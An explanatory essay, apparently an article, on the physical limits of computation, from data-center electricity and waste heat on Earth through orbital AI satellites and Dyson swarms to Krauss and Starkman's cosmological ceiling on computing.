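| Reversible computer radiating at 1,000 K, one error per million operations | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | 2 billion times |
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | 10⁴⁰ | 10²¹ times |
| Lloyd's laptop | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 8 × 10³¹ times |

If speed per kilogram doubled every two years, chips would need more than 200 years to match Lloyd's laptop. He thought it highly unlikely that exponential progress would last that long.

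Most of the gap comes from energy that the chip cannot use because it is locked up in matter. The H100 uses about 4 × 10⁻⁷ joules in each clock cycle, while the laptop computes with 2 × 10²³ times as much. The remaining factor of about 300 million comes from how slowly the chip uses its energy. With 10⁻¹⁶ joules, the Margolus-Levitin theorem would allow a flip in 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds, but one clock cycle takes 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. Engineers could reduce the gap in speed with better devices that still use ordinary matter. To eliminate the gap in energy, they would have to turn the whole computer into radiation and control it precisely enough to run a program.

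## Data centers on Earth

Data centers are the buildings full of computers that run AI and much of the internet. Worldwide, they used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate reported in Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. That is an average of 55 gigawatts (GW), roughly the output of 55 large nuclear reactors. The world generated 32,402 TWh that year, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026), so data centers used about 1.5% of it.

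### The build-out in late 2026

Data-center electricity use grew by 17% in 2025. In its annual outlook, published on November 19, 2026, the IEA expects it to double to 1,000 TWh by 2030 and AI facilities to account for about three-quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). The projection assumes that governments carry out the policies they have announced.

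The IEA also uses satellite images to follow 93 large sites built for AI. Their combined capacity rose from less than 2 GW to about 17 GW in the two years to September 2026. Once complete, they could draw about 50 GW, an average of about 540 MW per site. TechRadar's *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids* compares that total to the electricity demand of Great Britain. The world's data centers have a combined capacity of about 120 GW, and the IEA expects another 120 GW by 2030. The AI sites can't keep growing tenfold every two years, because within five years they would need more electricity than the world now generates.

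The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* expects that to rise by 75% in 2026, to more than $700 billion. Five of these companies together now invest more than the whole world does in oil and gas production. The November outlook puts investment in data centers at $565 billion for 2025 and expects a further $4 trillion by 2030, including the cost of grids, batteries and gas turbines.

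### Shortages that more building can relieve

In Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas, developers have planned far more data-center capacity than the local grids can now supply. The IEA does not expect them to build all of it. A new site may wait years for a grid connection, according to Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), and some governments now favor applicants who have credible plans, bring their own power or can use less when the grid is busy. A wind or solar project usually takes one to five years, but a transmission line can take three to five times longer.

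Some developers plan to generate their own power instead. In August 2026, they had plans for about 180 GW of gas-fired plants to supply data centers in the United States alone, one and a half times the combined capacity of all the world's data centers. Late deliveries of gas turbines are delaying much of this new capacity. Transformers, memory chips and skilled workers are also scarce, and so is advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that joins processors and memory chips into one unit. The IEA expects the bottlenecks to last for years and has lowered its forecast of electricity use because of them. Some communities also oppose new sites because they fear higher electricity bills, although the IEA has found no consistent link between data centers and electricity prices.

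Companies can relieve most of these shortages by building more factories and power lines, and high prices give them a reason to do so. A shortage of money is harder to overcome. If the technology companies' investment kept growing by 75% a year, it would exceed the present output of the world economy within ten years. In the long run, investment can't grow faster than the economy, and it will slow much sooner if AI earns less than investors expect.

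Building more does not remove the permanent limits. The Earth receives a fixed amount of sunlight, and it can shed more heat only by becoming warmer. The energy needed to erase a bit sets a third limit, at least for computers that are not reversible.

### Forethought's estimate of the room for growth

A March 2025 research note from Forethought estimated how far effective compute could grow before reaching such limits, setting aside regulation and other human constraints. Forethought published the note for feedback and said it was less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

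| Source of growth | Factors of ten | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 5 to match human learning, then 4 to 10 more |
| Better chips | 6 | From 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 5 | 100 times AI's share of electricity, 3,000 times more energy |
| More chips, with the Sun's whole output | 9 | About a billion times more energy than on Earth |

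Better software alone would give 12 factors of ten of growth, and better software and chips together would give 18. Including Earth-based energy would bring the total to 23, and using the Sun's whole output instead would bring it to 32.

Forethought assumed that data centers used 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity and that AI accounted for 10 to 20% of this, or 0.1 to 0.3% of the total. AI's share could grow about a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30%. Solar power on Earth could also supply around 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures today. Together, these increases would give AI about 300,000 times as much energy, or five and a half factors of ten, which Forethought rounded down to five.

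AI's share is already growing. By 2030, AI facilities should add nearly 400 TWh a year, more than 1% of the electricity the world generated in 2025. This would account for about a factor of five of the hundredfold increase.

The factor of 3,000 is much harder to reach. Even if we apply it only to electricity, it would require generating 1.1 × 10¹⁶ watts. Each square meter of the Earth's surface receives about 185 watts of sunlight on average, which a panel with an efficiency of 20% turns into 37 watts. The panels would have to cover almost 60% of the planet, including much of the ocean. Physics may allow this, but it would leave little room for forests, farms or marine life. The nine factors of ten from space follow from simple geometry, because the Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light.

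### The weakest step

The software figure compares a future AI system with a person. Forethought estimated that the human brain uses about 10²⁴ FLOP to learn over a lifetime. For GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, Forethought assumed that training computation would grow by the same factor from GPT-4 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which gave 10²⁹ FLOP. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the model would need 100,000 times as much computing to learn as a person does. Software as efficient as the brain would save that factor of 100,000, or five factors of ten.

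Learning could also become more efficient than it is in people, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution searched blindly for brain designs that had to be built from living cells. Forethought took its figure of 4 to 10 further factors of ten from Davidson and Houlden, which brought the total to between 9 and 15 factors of ten. The midpoint is 12, but the top of the range is a million times higher than the bottom.

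Both halves of this calculation are uncertain. If GPT-6 took 10²⁷ FLOP to train instead of 10²⁹, the midpoint would fall from 12 to 10. A language model also learns far more facts than any person, so the gap in efficiency may be smaller than the comparison assumes. A newborn's brain already has a structure that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to develop. The 10²⁴ FLOP do not include that evolutionary search, so software might need a similar starting structure to learn with as little computation as a child.

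The second half has even less evidence behind it. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) wrote that their estimate of the gains beyond human learning involved "a fair amount of guesswork". They put the total at 6 to 16 factors of ten, counted from the first AI that can fully automate AI research. In an online discussion of the paper, one of them explained that they had interviewed people about possible improvements, asked them to guess the size of the gains, and had reviewers check the results. The same person called an allowance for unlisted improvements "especially ungrounded".

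The estimate of 12 factors of ten from software may still be right, or even too low. Forethought thought the true figure could be higher, and a list of improvements can't include those nobody has thought of. At the threefold annual gain that Genewein and colleagues estimated for algorithms, 12 factors of ten would take about 25 years, far longer than the record of language models on which that rate is based. The 11 factors from chips and energy on Earth rest on known physics, whereas the 12 from software rest mostly on expert judgment. Adding the two together assumes that the best algorithms would run well on the most efficient chips, which may not be true if those algorithms constantly move data through memory.

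### How much heat the Earth can take

The heat from computers must eventually leave the planet as infrared radiation. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back to space. If people release additional heat at the surface, the Earth warms until its radiation balances the new total.

Radiation grows with the fourth power of temperature, so a small percentage increase in heat raises the temperature by a quarter of that percentage. If P is the absorbed sunlight, Q the added heat and T the surface temperature in kelvins, the warming is approximately

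ΔT = (T/4) × (Q/P).

The greenhouse effect cancels out of this formula as long as it traps the same fraction of the radiation. If the average surface temperature is 288 K, adding 5 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 25 times present human energy use, would warm the surface by (288/4) × (5 × 10¹⁴) / (1.2 × 10¹⁷), or 0.3 °C.

Feedbacks would increase this warming. Warmer air holds more water vapor, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) compared an equivalent formula with climate simulations of the heat that people might release in the continental United States and western Europe by 2100. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming, and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

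Waste heat hardly affects the global climate today. Balbi and Lingam put it at 0.04 watts per square meter, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. By the formula, all of today's human energy use warms the planet by about 0.01 °C. Data centers could use 9,000 times as much power as in 2025 before they reached 5 × 10¹⁴ watts. If AI used 300,000 times its present power, as in Forethought's estimate, it would add about 2 × 10¹⁵ watts. If reactors supplied that power, the heat would warm the surface by more than 1 °C before counting feedbacks.

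The next table shows how many 8-bit operations per second different amounts of power could support if all the power went to the chips. The calculations use the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, that of the best conventional transistors, and Forethought's ceiling on efficiency.

| Power | H100 | Best conventional transistors | Forethought's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers in 2025, 5.5 × 10¹⁰ watts | 3 × 10²³ | 7 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10³⁰ |
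| Heat for 0.3 °C of warming, 5 × 10¹⁴ watts | 3 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10²⁹ | 1.5 × 10³⁴ |
| All the sunlight the Earth absorbs, 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts | 7 × 10²⁹ | 1.4 × 10³² | 4 × 10³⁶ |

Waste heat limits how many watts computers can use, but more efficient chips can do more operations with each watt. Moving to the right in the table therefore doesn't warm the planet further.

### Why captured sunlight adds less heat

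All the energy that fission and fusion reactors release is new heat for the planet, because it would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei. A solar panel mostly absorbs sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. The computer turns the panel's electricity back into heat, so the planet gains only the energy of the light that the bare ground would have reflected.

Suppose 100 watts of sunlight fall on ground that reflects 30% of it. The bare ground absorbs 70 watts. A dark panel that reflects only 10% absorbs 90 watts, so the planet gains 20. In general, if A is the share of light that the ground reflects and Aₛ the share that the panel reflects, the extra heat per watt of captured sunlight is

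(A − Aₛ) / (1 − Aₛ),

which is 0.22 watts in this example. Balbi and Lingam call their result a lower bound, because it assumes that the panel converts all the light it absorbs into useful energy. A panel with an efficiency of 20% makes 20 watts of electricity from the original 100, so it adds one watt of heat for each watt of electricity. A nuclear plant that converts a third of its heat into electricity adds three.

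The advantage of solar power therefore depends on what the panel covers. A panel over dark water would add almost no heat, but one over bright desert sand could add more than in the example. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes solar and wind power as thermodynamically safe because they only redirect existing flows of heat. This is approximately true of wind and of panels on dark surfaces, but it overlooks the heat that panels add on brighter surfaces by reducing reflection. Solar power on Earth is also limited by the amount of sunlight that arrives. With fusion, heat becomes the limit, because the oceans hold enough fuel for an enormous expansion.

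### What happens if growth stays exponential

Two papers from 2026 argue that AI could bring these limits within reach. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculated how long energy use could keep growing at a constant rate r. If it has to increase by a factor F to reach a limit, the time is

t = (ln F) / r.

Even a huge resource runs out quickly when its use grows exponentially, because the time it lasts increases only with the logarithm of its size. The oceans contain enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, to supply the world's present energy use for about 25 billion years. If use grows by 15% a year, the deuterium lasts about 147 years. Heat would become a problem much sooner. Nachtrieb and Smith found that the Earth's surface would reach 100 °C after 67 years of such growth. Their simulation keeps expanding fusion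 power until the deuterium runs out around 2200, but it leaves out the climate. By their formula, the surface could reach 100 °C before then.

The calculation applies a 15% growth rate, taken from the recent growth of data centers, to all human energy use, which grew by only about 2% a year between 1964 and 2024. If only data centers grow that fast, starting from their 485 TWh in 2025, the same limit is about 106 years away instead of 67. The calculation also fits a starting temperature of −18 °C, which is what the Earth would have without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual average of 15 °C shortens the 67 years to about 62. These corrections matter less than the assumption that growth will continue at the same rate for generations.

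The blog Centauri Dreams describes a similar calculation by the astronomer Greg Laughlin and colleagues, who estimated that artificial computing uses one five-millionth as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight. They expected this power use to grow exponentially and exceed all of that sunlight in roughly a century, which also implies growth of about 15% a year.

When data centers would reach the 5 × 10¹⁴ watts that warm the planet by 0.3 °C depends almost entirely on how fast their power use grows, which is a matter of economics. At 15% a year, it would take about 61 years. At 3% a year, it would take about 300. If data centers kept adding about 12 GW a year, as the IEA expects until 2030, it would take more than 40,000 years.

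Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that might slow AI's growth, including electricity prices, more efficient machines and a shortage of training data. They also expect energy savings as the industry moves from training models to running them, but this argument is weak, because billions of uses that each take little energy can together need more than a few large training runs. Their model keeps growth rates constant despite all of these factors. They conclude that collecting solar energy in space is the obvious next step. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would benefit if they are right.

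Zhu and Zhu's argument also depends on exponential growth continuing. If it does, they write, the Earth's capacity for heat will limit AI in the coming decades more than data or money will. They give no figure for that capacity, but they say the planet is already close to the most heat it can shed, and they warn that the climate could change abruptly once heat passes a critical point. Abrupt changes are possible, but the simple heat balance has no fixed maximum, because a warmer planet radiates more heat. Present waste heat is also tiny compared with the effect of greenhouse gases.

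Their more unusual claim is that AI could reduce the total heat that people produce. They describe this with the equation

total heat = present heat − heat saved by AI + heat from AI's computers.

Zhu and Zhu estimate that finding the best routes for the world's 40,000 large cargo ships would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing, while poor routes waste tens of thousands of tons of fuel. They recognize that cheaper shipping could lead people to ship more, which would use up the savings. They therefore recommend a limit that keeps total heat near its present level, with AI growing only as it saves energy elsewhere.

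Such savings can't offset unlimited growth, since AI can't save more energy than people use. Eliminating all of today's waste heat would offset only 4% of the 5 × 10¹⁴ watts. But computing could still grow a great deal under a fixed limit on heat. If data centers used a tenth of the energy people use now, they would have about 36 times as much power as in 2025. Replacing chips like the H100 with the best conventional transistors would multiply the number of operations by another 200, for a total increase of about 7,000 times.

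## Computers powered by the whole Sun

A computer in orbit radiates most of its heat straight into space, so it largely avoids the limit on how much heat the Earth can take. In an orbit that follows the line between day and night, a solar panel is also almost never in shadow and can collect up to eight times as much energy a year as one on the ground at mid-latitudes. Google and SpaceX both plan to run AI on satellites in such orbits.

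### The plans of Google and SpaceX

Google calls its research program Project Suncatcher. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes a cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometer, carrying Google's AI chips (TPUs) and exchanging data by laser. On October 1, 2026, Google launched a refrigerator-sized prototype with four of these chips. Later that month, the satellite ran a small language model and sent back a haiku. The satellite generates only one kilowatt and can run one chip at a time for about 20 minutes, according to Business Today's *Google's AI satellite sends first poem from space using onboard chip*. The test showed only that one chip can work in orbit for short periods, although Information Age's *Pings in space* presented it as confirmation that large data centers in space are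 viable. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the laser links.

On January 30, 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million data-center satellites. It called them a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses all the power of its star, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC approved the plan on November 25. SpaceX must have its first satellite working by November 2033 and all million by November 2040, or it loses the license. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) adds that SpaceX still needs approval of its debris plan for satellites above 600 kilometers. For comparison, people have launched only about 28,000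 satellites since 1957, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026). SpaceX aims to launch its first data-center satellite in the third quarter of 2027.

Each satellite of the first design, AI1, would use an average of 175 kilowatts for computing. A million of them would use 175 gigawatts, almost one and a half times the current capacity of all the world's data centers. The Sun's output is about 2 × 10¹⁵ times what the million satellites would use.

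### Heat, launch costs, radiation and links

In a vacuum, a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. Each side of a flat panel at a temperature T radiates at most σT⁴ watts per square meter, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. That is about 460 watts at 27 °C. The Free Press Journal's *How Will SpaceX's AI Data Centres Work In Space?* lists 160 square meters of radiators for AI1. If both sides radiate, the radiators would have to run at about 40 °C on average and 70 °C at the peak load of 250 kilowatts. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* lists 110 square meters, which would raise these temperatures to about 70 °C and 100 °C. The panels would need to be somewhat hotter still, because they also absorb heat from the Earth.

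The astrophysicist Adam Becker called the million-satellite plan "a fantasy", partly because of physical limits on cooling. The temperatures above suggest that cooling doesn't rule out a single satellite, but the cooling equipment adds weight. Radiators are among the heaviest parts of Google's prototype, according to WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026).

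Weight matters because launches are expensive. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues based their estimate on a Starlink satellite, which weighs about 20 kilograms per kilowatt of solar power and lasts five years. At $200 per kilogram, launching it would cost about $810 a year per kilowatt over those five years. That is comparable to the $570 to $3,000 a year that US data centers pay for a kilowatt of electricity, though the estimate leaves out the price of the satellite. But launches now cost $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*.

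SpaceX's prices have fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass it has launched. At that rate, the price would fall from $1,800 per kilogram to $200 after almost ten doublings from 400 tons, since 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11. SpaceX would have to launch about 370,000 more tons, or about 1,800 full loads of its new rocket, Starship. The Google team thinks this could happen by about 2035, but Starship is still making test flights.

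Radiation damages chips gradually and can also flip single bits. When the Google team put a TPU in a proton beam, its memory began to show irregularities at almost three times the dose expected in five years. A dose 20 times the five-year amount caused no permanent failure. The beam also caused errors that the chip did not detect, at a rate that implies about nine a year for each chip in orbit. If a chip answered one question per second, about one answer in three million would be affected. Training is more vulnerable because many chips work on the same model for weeks or months. With 10,000 chips, an undetected error would occur about every six minutes, and the team says the effect on training needs further study.

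Training also requires faster links than satellites have now. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that each link must carry about 10 trillion bits per second, at least a hundred times more than commercial satellite lasers can. A laser beam spreads out as it travels, so a receiver twice as far away gets a quarter of the light. Google's satellites would therefore fly only 100 to 200 meters from their neighbors. SpaceX's would be too far apart to share processing effectively, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) instead proposes a single long satellite whose chips communicate over half a meter of copper wire.

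### A swarm that captures all the sunlight

The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilization might surround its star with structures that capture all of its light, and astronomers now call this a Dyson sphere. A solid shell would be unstable, so the sphere would have to be a swarm of separate satellites. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Jason Wright, 2023) estimates that a layer one centimeter thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would take about as much material as the Earth contains.

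At the room-temperature Landauer limit of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, the Sun's output would be enough to erase 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second. Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop could flip bits at about 4,000 times that rate, but it could erase only 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits per second.

The size of the swarm determines its temperature. It has to radiate as much power as it absorbs, or it would keep heating up. If it forms a complete sphere of radius R that radiates outward, and the Sun's output is L, then

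L = 4πR²σT⁴.

The temperature is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the distance. A larger radiator in space lowers the total energy needed for an erasure, which a refrigerator on Earth does not, because the surroundings in space are only about three degrees above absolute zero. The next table gives distances in astronomical units (au), where 1 au is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and shows how many erasures the Sun's output could power at each temperature.

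| Distance from the Sun | Area compared with 1 au | Temperature | Erasures per second | Time for light to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 au | 0.01 | 1,246 K | 3 × 10⁴⁶ | 1.7 minutes |
| 1 au | 1 | 394 K | 1 × 10⁴⁷ | 17 minutes |
| 10 au | 100 | 125 K | 3 × 10⁴⁷ | 2.8 hours |
| 100 au | 10,000 | 39 K | 1 × 10⁴⁸ | 28 hours |

Moving the swarm from 1 au to 10 au cuts the energy needed for each erasure to about a third, but signals take ten times as long and the swarm needs a hundred times the area. A swarm at room temperature would be at about 1.7 au, slightly outside the orbit of Mars.

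### Bradbury's Matrioshka brain

In the late 1990s, Robert Bradbury proposed a computer made of several Dyson spheres, one inside another, which he called a Matrioshka brain after the Russian nesting dolls. The innermost shell would run on sunlight and give off waste heat at a high temperature. The next shell would run on that heat and give off its own at a lower temperature, and so on outward. The aim was to get as much computing as possible from a star by using the same energy several times.

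Wright found that the extra shells add nothing if the computers work at the Landauer limit. His argument depends on entropy, the measure of disorder that also determined the memory of Lloyd's laptop. Each erased bit adds at least k ln 2 of entropy to the outgoing heat. Light with power L and temperature T carries away entropy at a rate of 4L/3T, so cooler light carries more entropy for the same energy. A shell at temperature T₁ receives sunlight at the temperature of the Sun's surface, Tₛ, and radiates the same power at T₁. The number of bits it can erase per second is the entropy it adds, divided by k ln 2:

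r₁ = (4L / 3k ln 2) × (1/T₁ − 1/Tₛ).

A second shell, farther out, receives light at T₁ and radiates it at T₂:

r₂ = (4L / 3k ln 2) × (1/T₂ − 1/T₁).

When we add the two rates, T₁ cancels out, which leaves

r₁ + r₂ = (4L / 3k ln 2) × (1/T₂ − 1/Tₛ).

Two nested shells could together erase exactly as many bits per second as the outer shell could alone. For example, a shell at 0.1 au could erase 0.33 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second, and a second shell at 10 au, running on the first one's waste heat, could erase 3.82 × 10⁴⁷. Without the inner shell, the outer one could erase all 4.15 × 10⁴⁷. These figures are slightly higher than those in the table, mainly because of the factor of 4/3 for light.

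Wright also considered a less efficient engine, a common model of practical heat engines that converts a fraction 1 − √(T_cold/T_hot) of the heat into work. With this engine, adding the inner shell at 0.1 au would reduce the total by about 14%.

Nesting shells can help if the computers work so far above the Landauer limit that an operation takes the same energy at any temperature, as is roughly true of present chips. A joule that runs a chip in one shell can then do nearly as much work again in the next. Wright calculated that five shells, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K, could together do work equal to about 3.6 times the Sun's output, while a single shell can never exceed one times that output. But the coldest shell would have a radius of about 1,550 au and more than two million times the area of a shell at 1 au. And if the computers later came close to the Landauer limit, the inner shells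 would no longer add anything.

Wright's analysis is compatible with Bradbury's idea of running a computer on all the light of a star, but it counts against the nested design that gave the Matrioshka brain its name, at least for the very efficient computers that would get the most computing out of a star.

### Small, hot shells

Wright argues against building one very large, cold shell, even though it would allow the most erasures, because material is presumably hard to obtain. The number of erasures grows with the square root of the shell's radius, while the mass grows with the square of the radius. The computing rate is therefore proportional to the fourth root of the mass, so doubling the mass adds only about 19%.

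A civilization with too little material to surround its star should put its computers as close to the star as they can survive. A square meter of panel at 0.1 au gets 100 times as much sunlight as one at 1 au. Erasing a bit takes about three times as much energy there, so the panel can power roughly 30 times as many erasures. At 0.1 au, a complete shell would be hotter than 970 °C, far too hot for present chips, so better materials would help more than extra mass.

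Satellites in a real swarm would also shade one another. If they orbited at random and had just enough total area to cover the sphere, they would catch only 63% of the light. With three times that area, they would catch 95%. Wright expects that an efficient swarm would have some shading and a total area a few times that of the sphere. He warns that builders would face constraints we can't foresee.

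### One mind or many

Communication delay, which Wright's analysis leaves out, is another reason to keep the swarm small. In a swarm at 1 au from the Sun, a question sent to the far side would take 17 minutes to arrive, and the answer would take another 17 to return. A language model that writes 100 words per second would write 200,000 words, about two novels, in that time.

Light needs 17 minutes to cross the swarm. The swarm could still work as a single mind if every step of its thinking waited for results from the far side, but it would take only about 32,000 steps a year. An H100 chip goes through that many clock cycles in 17 millionths of a second. A cluster of satellites like Google's is much better suited to working as a unit, because light could cross it 150 million times in those 17 minutes.

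Distance also limits how much data the satellites can exchange. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a five-watt laser with ten-centimeter telescopes delivers at most 1.6 millionths of a watt over 5,000 kilometers. Across the Earth's orbit, which is 60,000 times farther, the same equipment would deliver 3.6 billion times less power, enough for about 50 bits per second. Larger telescopes would increase that rate, and the satellites could relay messages through their neighbors, but the messages still couldn't travel faster than light.

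Each cluster would therefore have to do most of its computing alone and send the others its results. Two clusters that started with the same knowledge and goals could make conflicting decisions before a message from either reached the other. The swarm could test an enormous number of designs or run a great many separate minds at once. But if each step of an argument depended on the one before, a single cluster would finish it sooner than the whole swarm would by passing it between clusters.

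## A civilization that computes until the end of the universe

The Sun will run out of fuel in about five billion years, but smaller stars will shine for trillions, and the matter in all of them contains far more energy than they will ever emit. A civilization could also get more computing out of a fixed store of energy by waiting, because erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings and the universe cools as it expands. Physicists disagree about whether such a civilization could go on computing forever.

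### Endless thoughts on finite energy

In 1979 Freeman Dyson, who had earlier proposed surrounding a star with solar collectors, argued that a civilization could keep computing until the end of the universe. He assumed that a mind depends on the structure of a brain and not on its material, so it could move into whatever hardware works best in the cold. He also assumed that a mind at half the temperature would have the same thoughts at half the speed. Each thought would then take half the energy, and the mind would use a quarter of the power.

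If the energy per thought keeps falling fast enough, infinitely many thoughts can take a finite amount of energy, but the mind must still get rid of its waste heat. A mind that thinks without pause at a temperature T produces heat in proportion to T², but Dyson calculated that a radiator with a fixed number of electrons can lose heat only in proportion to T³. As the temperature drops, the most heat the radiator can lose falls faster than the heat the mind produces. A society as complex as humanity, with as many electrons as the Earth's living things contain, could not cool below about 10⁻²¹ K. Dyson's solution was for the society to hibernate for a growing share of the time, while its radiator kept working.

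Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, set out the sum. Suppose the temperature falls with time as t⁻ᵖ and the share of time awake falls at the same rate. The average speed of thought is then proportional to t⁻²ᵖ and the average power to t⁻³ᵖ, so from now on

total thoughts ∝ ∫ t⁻²ᵖ dt and total energy ∝ ∫ t⁻³ᵖ dt.

The integral of t⁻ⁿ over the whole future is finite if n is greater than 1 and infinite otherwise. The total number of thoughts is infinite if p is at most 1/2, and the total energy used is finite if p is greater than 1/3. Dyson chose p = 3/8, which satisfies both conditions. In the next table, one unit is the number of thoughts the society would have in 14 billion years at its present speed.

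| Age of the universe compared with now | Temperature and share of time awake, compared with now | Thoughts so far | Energy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ times | 1/1,000 | 396 | 10% |
| 10¹⁶ times | 1/1,000,000 | 40,000 | 1% |
| 10²⁴ times | 1/1,000,000,000 | 4 million | 0.1% |

With each step down the table, the society uses nine-tenths of its remaining energy and has about a hundred times as many thoughts in total. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as humanity could live forever on about 6 × 10³⁰ joules, as much energy as the Sun emits in a few hours.

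### The event horizon and the lowest temperature

Dyson assumed that gravity would keep slowing the expansion of the universe. In 1998 astronomers reported that the expansion is speeding up, and they call the unknown cause dark energy. If the density of dark energy stays constant, distances will eventually grow as e^(Ht), where H is the expansion rate, about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ per second. A galaxy at a distance d then recedes at a speed Hd, which reaches the speed of light at d = c/H, about 14 billion light-years. Light that sets out toward us from beyond that distance, called the event horizon, will never arrive.

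Like a black hole, this horizon gives off faint heat radiation, with a temperature of

T = ħH / 2πk ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K.

A computer can get colder than the horizon's radiation only with a refrigerator, which uses energy. The radiation can't power the computer, because drawing energy from it requires a colder body, and cooling that body takes more energy than the radiation can then supply. Each erasure therefore uses at least a fixed amount of energy, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of erasures. This rules out Dyson's scheme if dark energy is constant.

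Krauss and Starkman argued that hibernation would fail even without a lowest temperature, because the sleepers would need an alarm clock to wake them. The clock needs energy too, and a clock made of a finite number of particles will eventually break. If it breaks while everyone is asleep, nobody will wake up to repair it. Krauss and Starkman also pointed out that Dyson's formula for the radiator stops working once the wavelength of the heat is much larger than the radiator.

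### How much energy a civilization could gather

In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman (2004) calculated the most computing any civilization could do in such a universe. They imagined machines that travel outward in all directions at almost the speed of light, turn the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home.

Because space keeps expanding, a light signal sent today can only ever reach places that are now within a distance of c/H, called the horizon. The outward and return trips together must fit within that distance, so the machines can go only halfway to the horizon, which limits them to an eighth of the volume inside it. The expansion also stretches and weakens the light on its way home, and Krauss and Starkman calculated that an eighth of the energy sent would arrive on average. The civilization would therefore receive 1/64 of the energy of the matter inside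 the horizon.

To find that energy, we multiply the volume, (4π/3)(c/H)³, by the energy density of matter, Ωₘ × 3H²c²/8πG. Here G is the gravitational constant and Ωₘ is matter's share of all the energy in the universe, about 27%. The product is Ωₘc⁵/2GH, and 1/64 of it is

E = Ωₘc⁵ / 128GH ≈ 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

Erasing one bit at the horizon's temperature takes kT ln 2, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules. Dividing the first number by the second gives the ceiling:

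N = E / (kT ln 2) ≈ 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits.

The formula seems to count the thinning of matter twice. A region that expands with the universe keeps all its atoms, so the matter the machines meet is more spread out, but the total amount is the same. Without the double counting, about 36% of the energy would arrive instead of an eighth, and the ceiling would be 2.9 times higher. Krauss and Starkman say that a more realistic history of the expansion would also roughly double their figure, but neither change matters much for a number this large.

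The machines could instead compute where they are and send home only the results, which take less energy to transmit. But each machine would have to finish before it lost contact, and Krauss and Starkman estimate that this would allow only about a sixth as many bits. They also note that computing power could not keep doubling every 18 months for more than about 600 years, since the 400 doublings in that time would multiply it by 2.6 × 10¹²⁰.

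This ceiling applies to erasures. A reversible computer that made one error per million operations could perform between 10¹²⁴ and 10¹²⁵ operations in all.

### Finitely many different computations

Even a reversible computer that never made an error would eventually run out of new computations. Krauss and Starkman pointed out that a finite supply of information allows only a finite number of distinct computations. If a computer with n bits of memory follows fixed rules and receives no new input, it must return to an earlier state after at most 2ⁿ steps, and from then on it repeats itself. A three-bit computer, for example, would return to an earlier state within eight steps.

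Most computers would run out of energy before they ran out of distinct computations. A memory of only 400 bits has more possible states than the 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ erasures that the gathered energy could power. The limit on distinct computations matters for a machine that can run almost without erasing anything. Such a machine could run forever, but it would eventually repeat its computations, and an agent that computes to find answers would gain nothing from the repeats.

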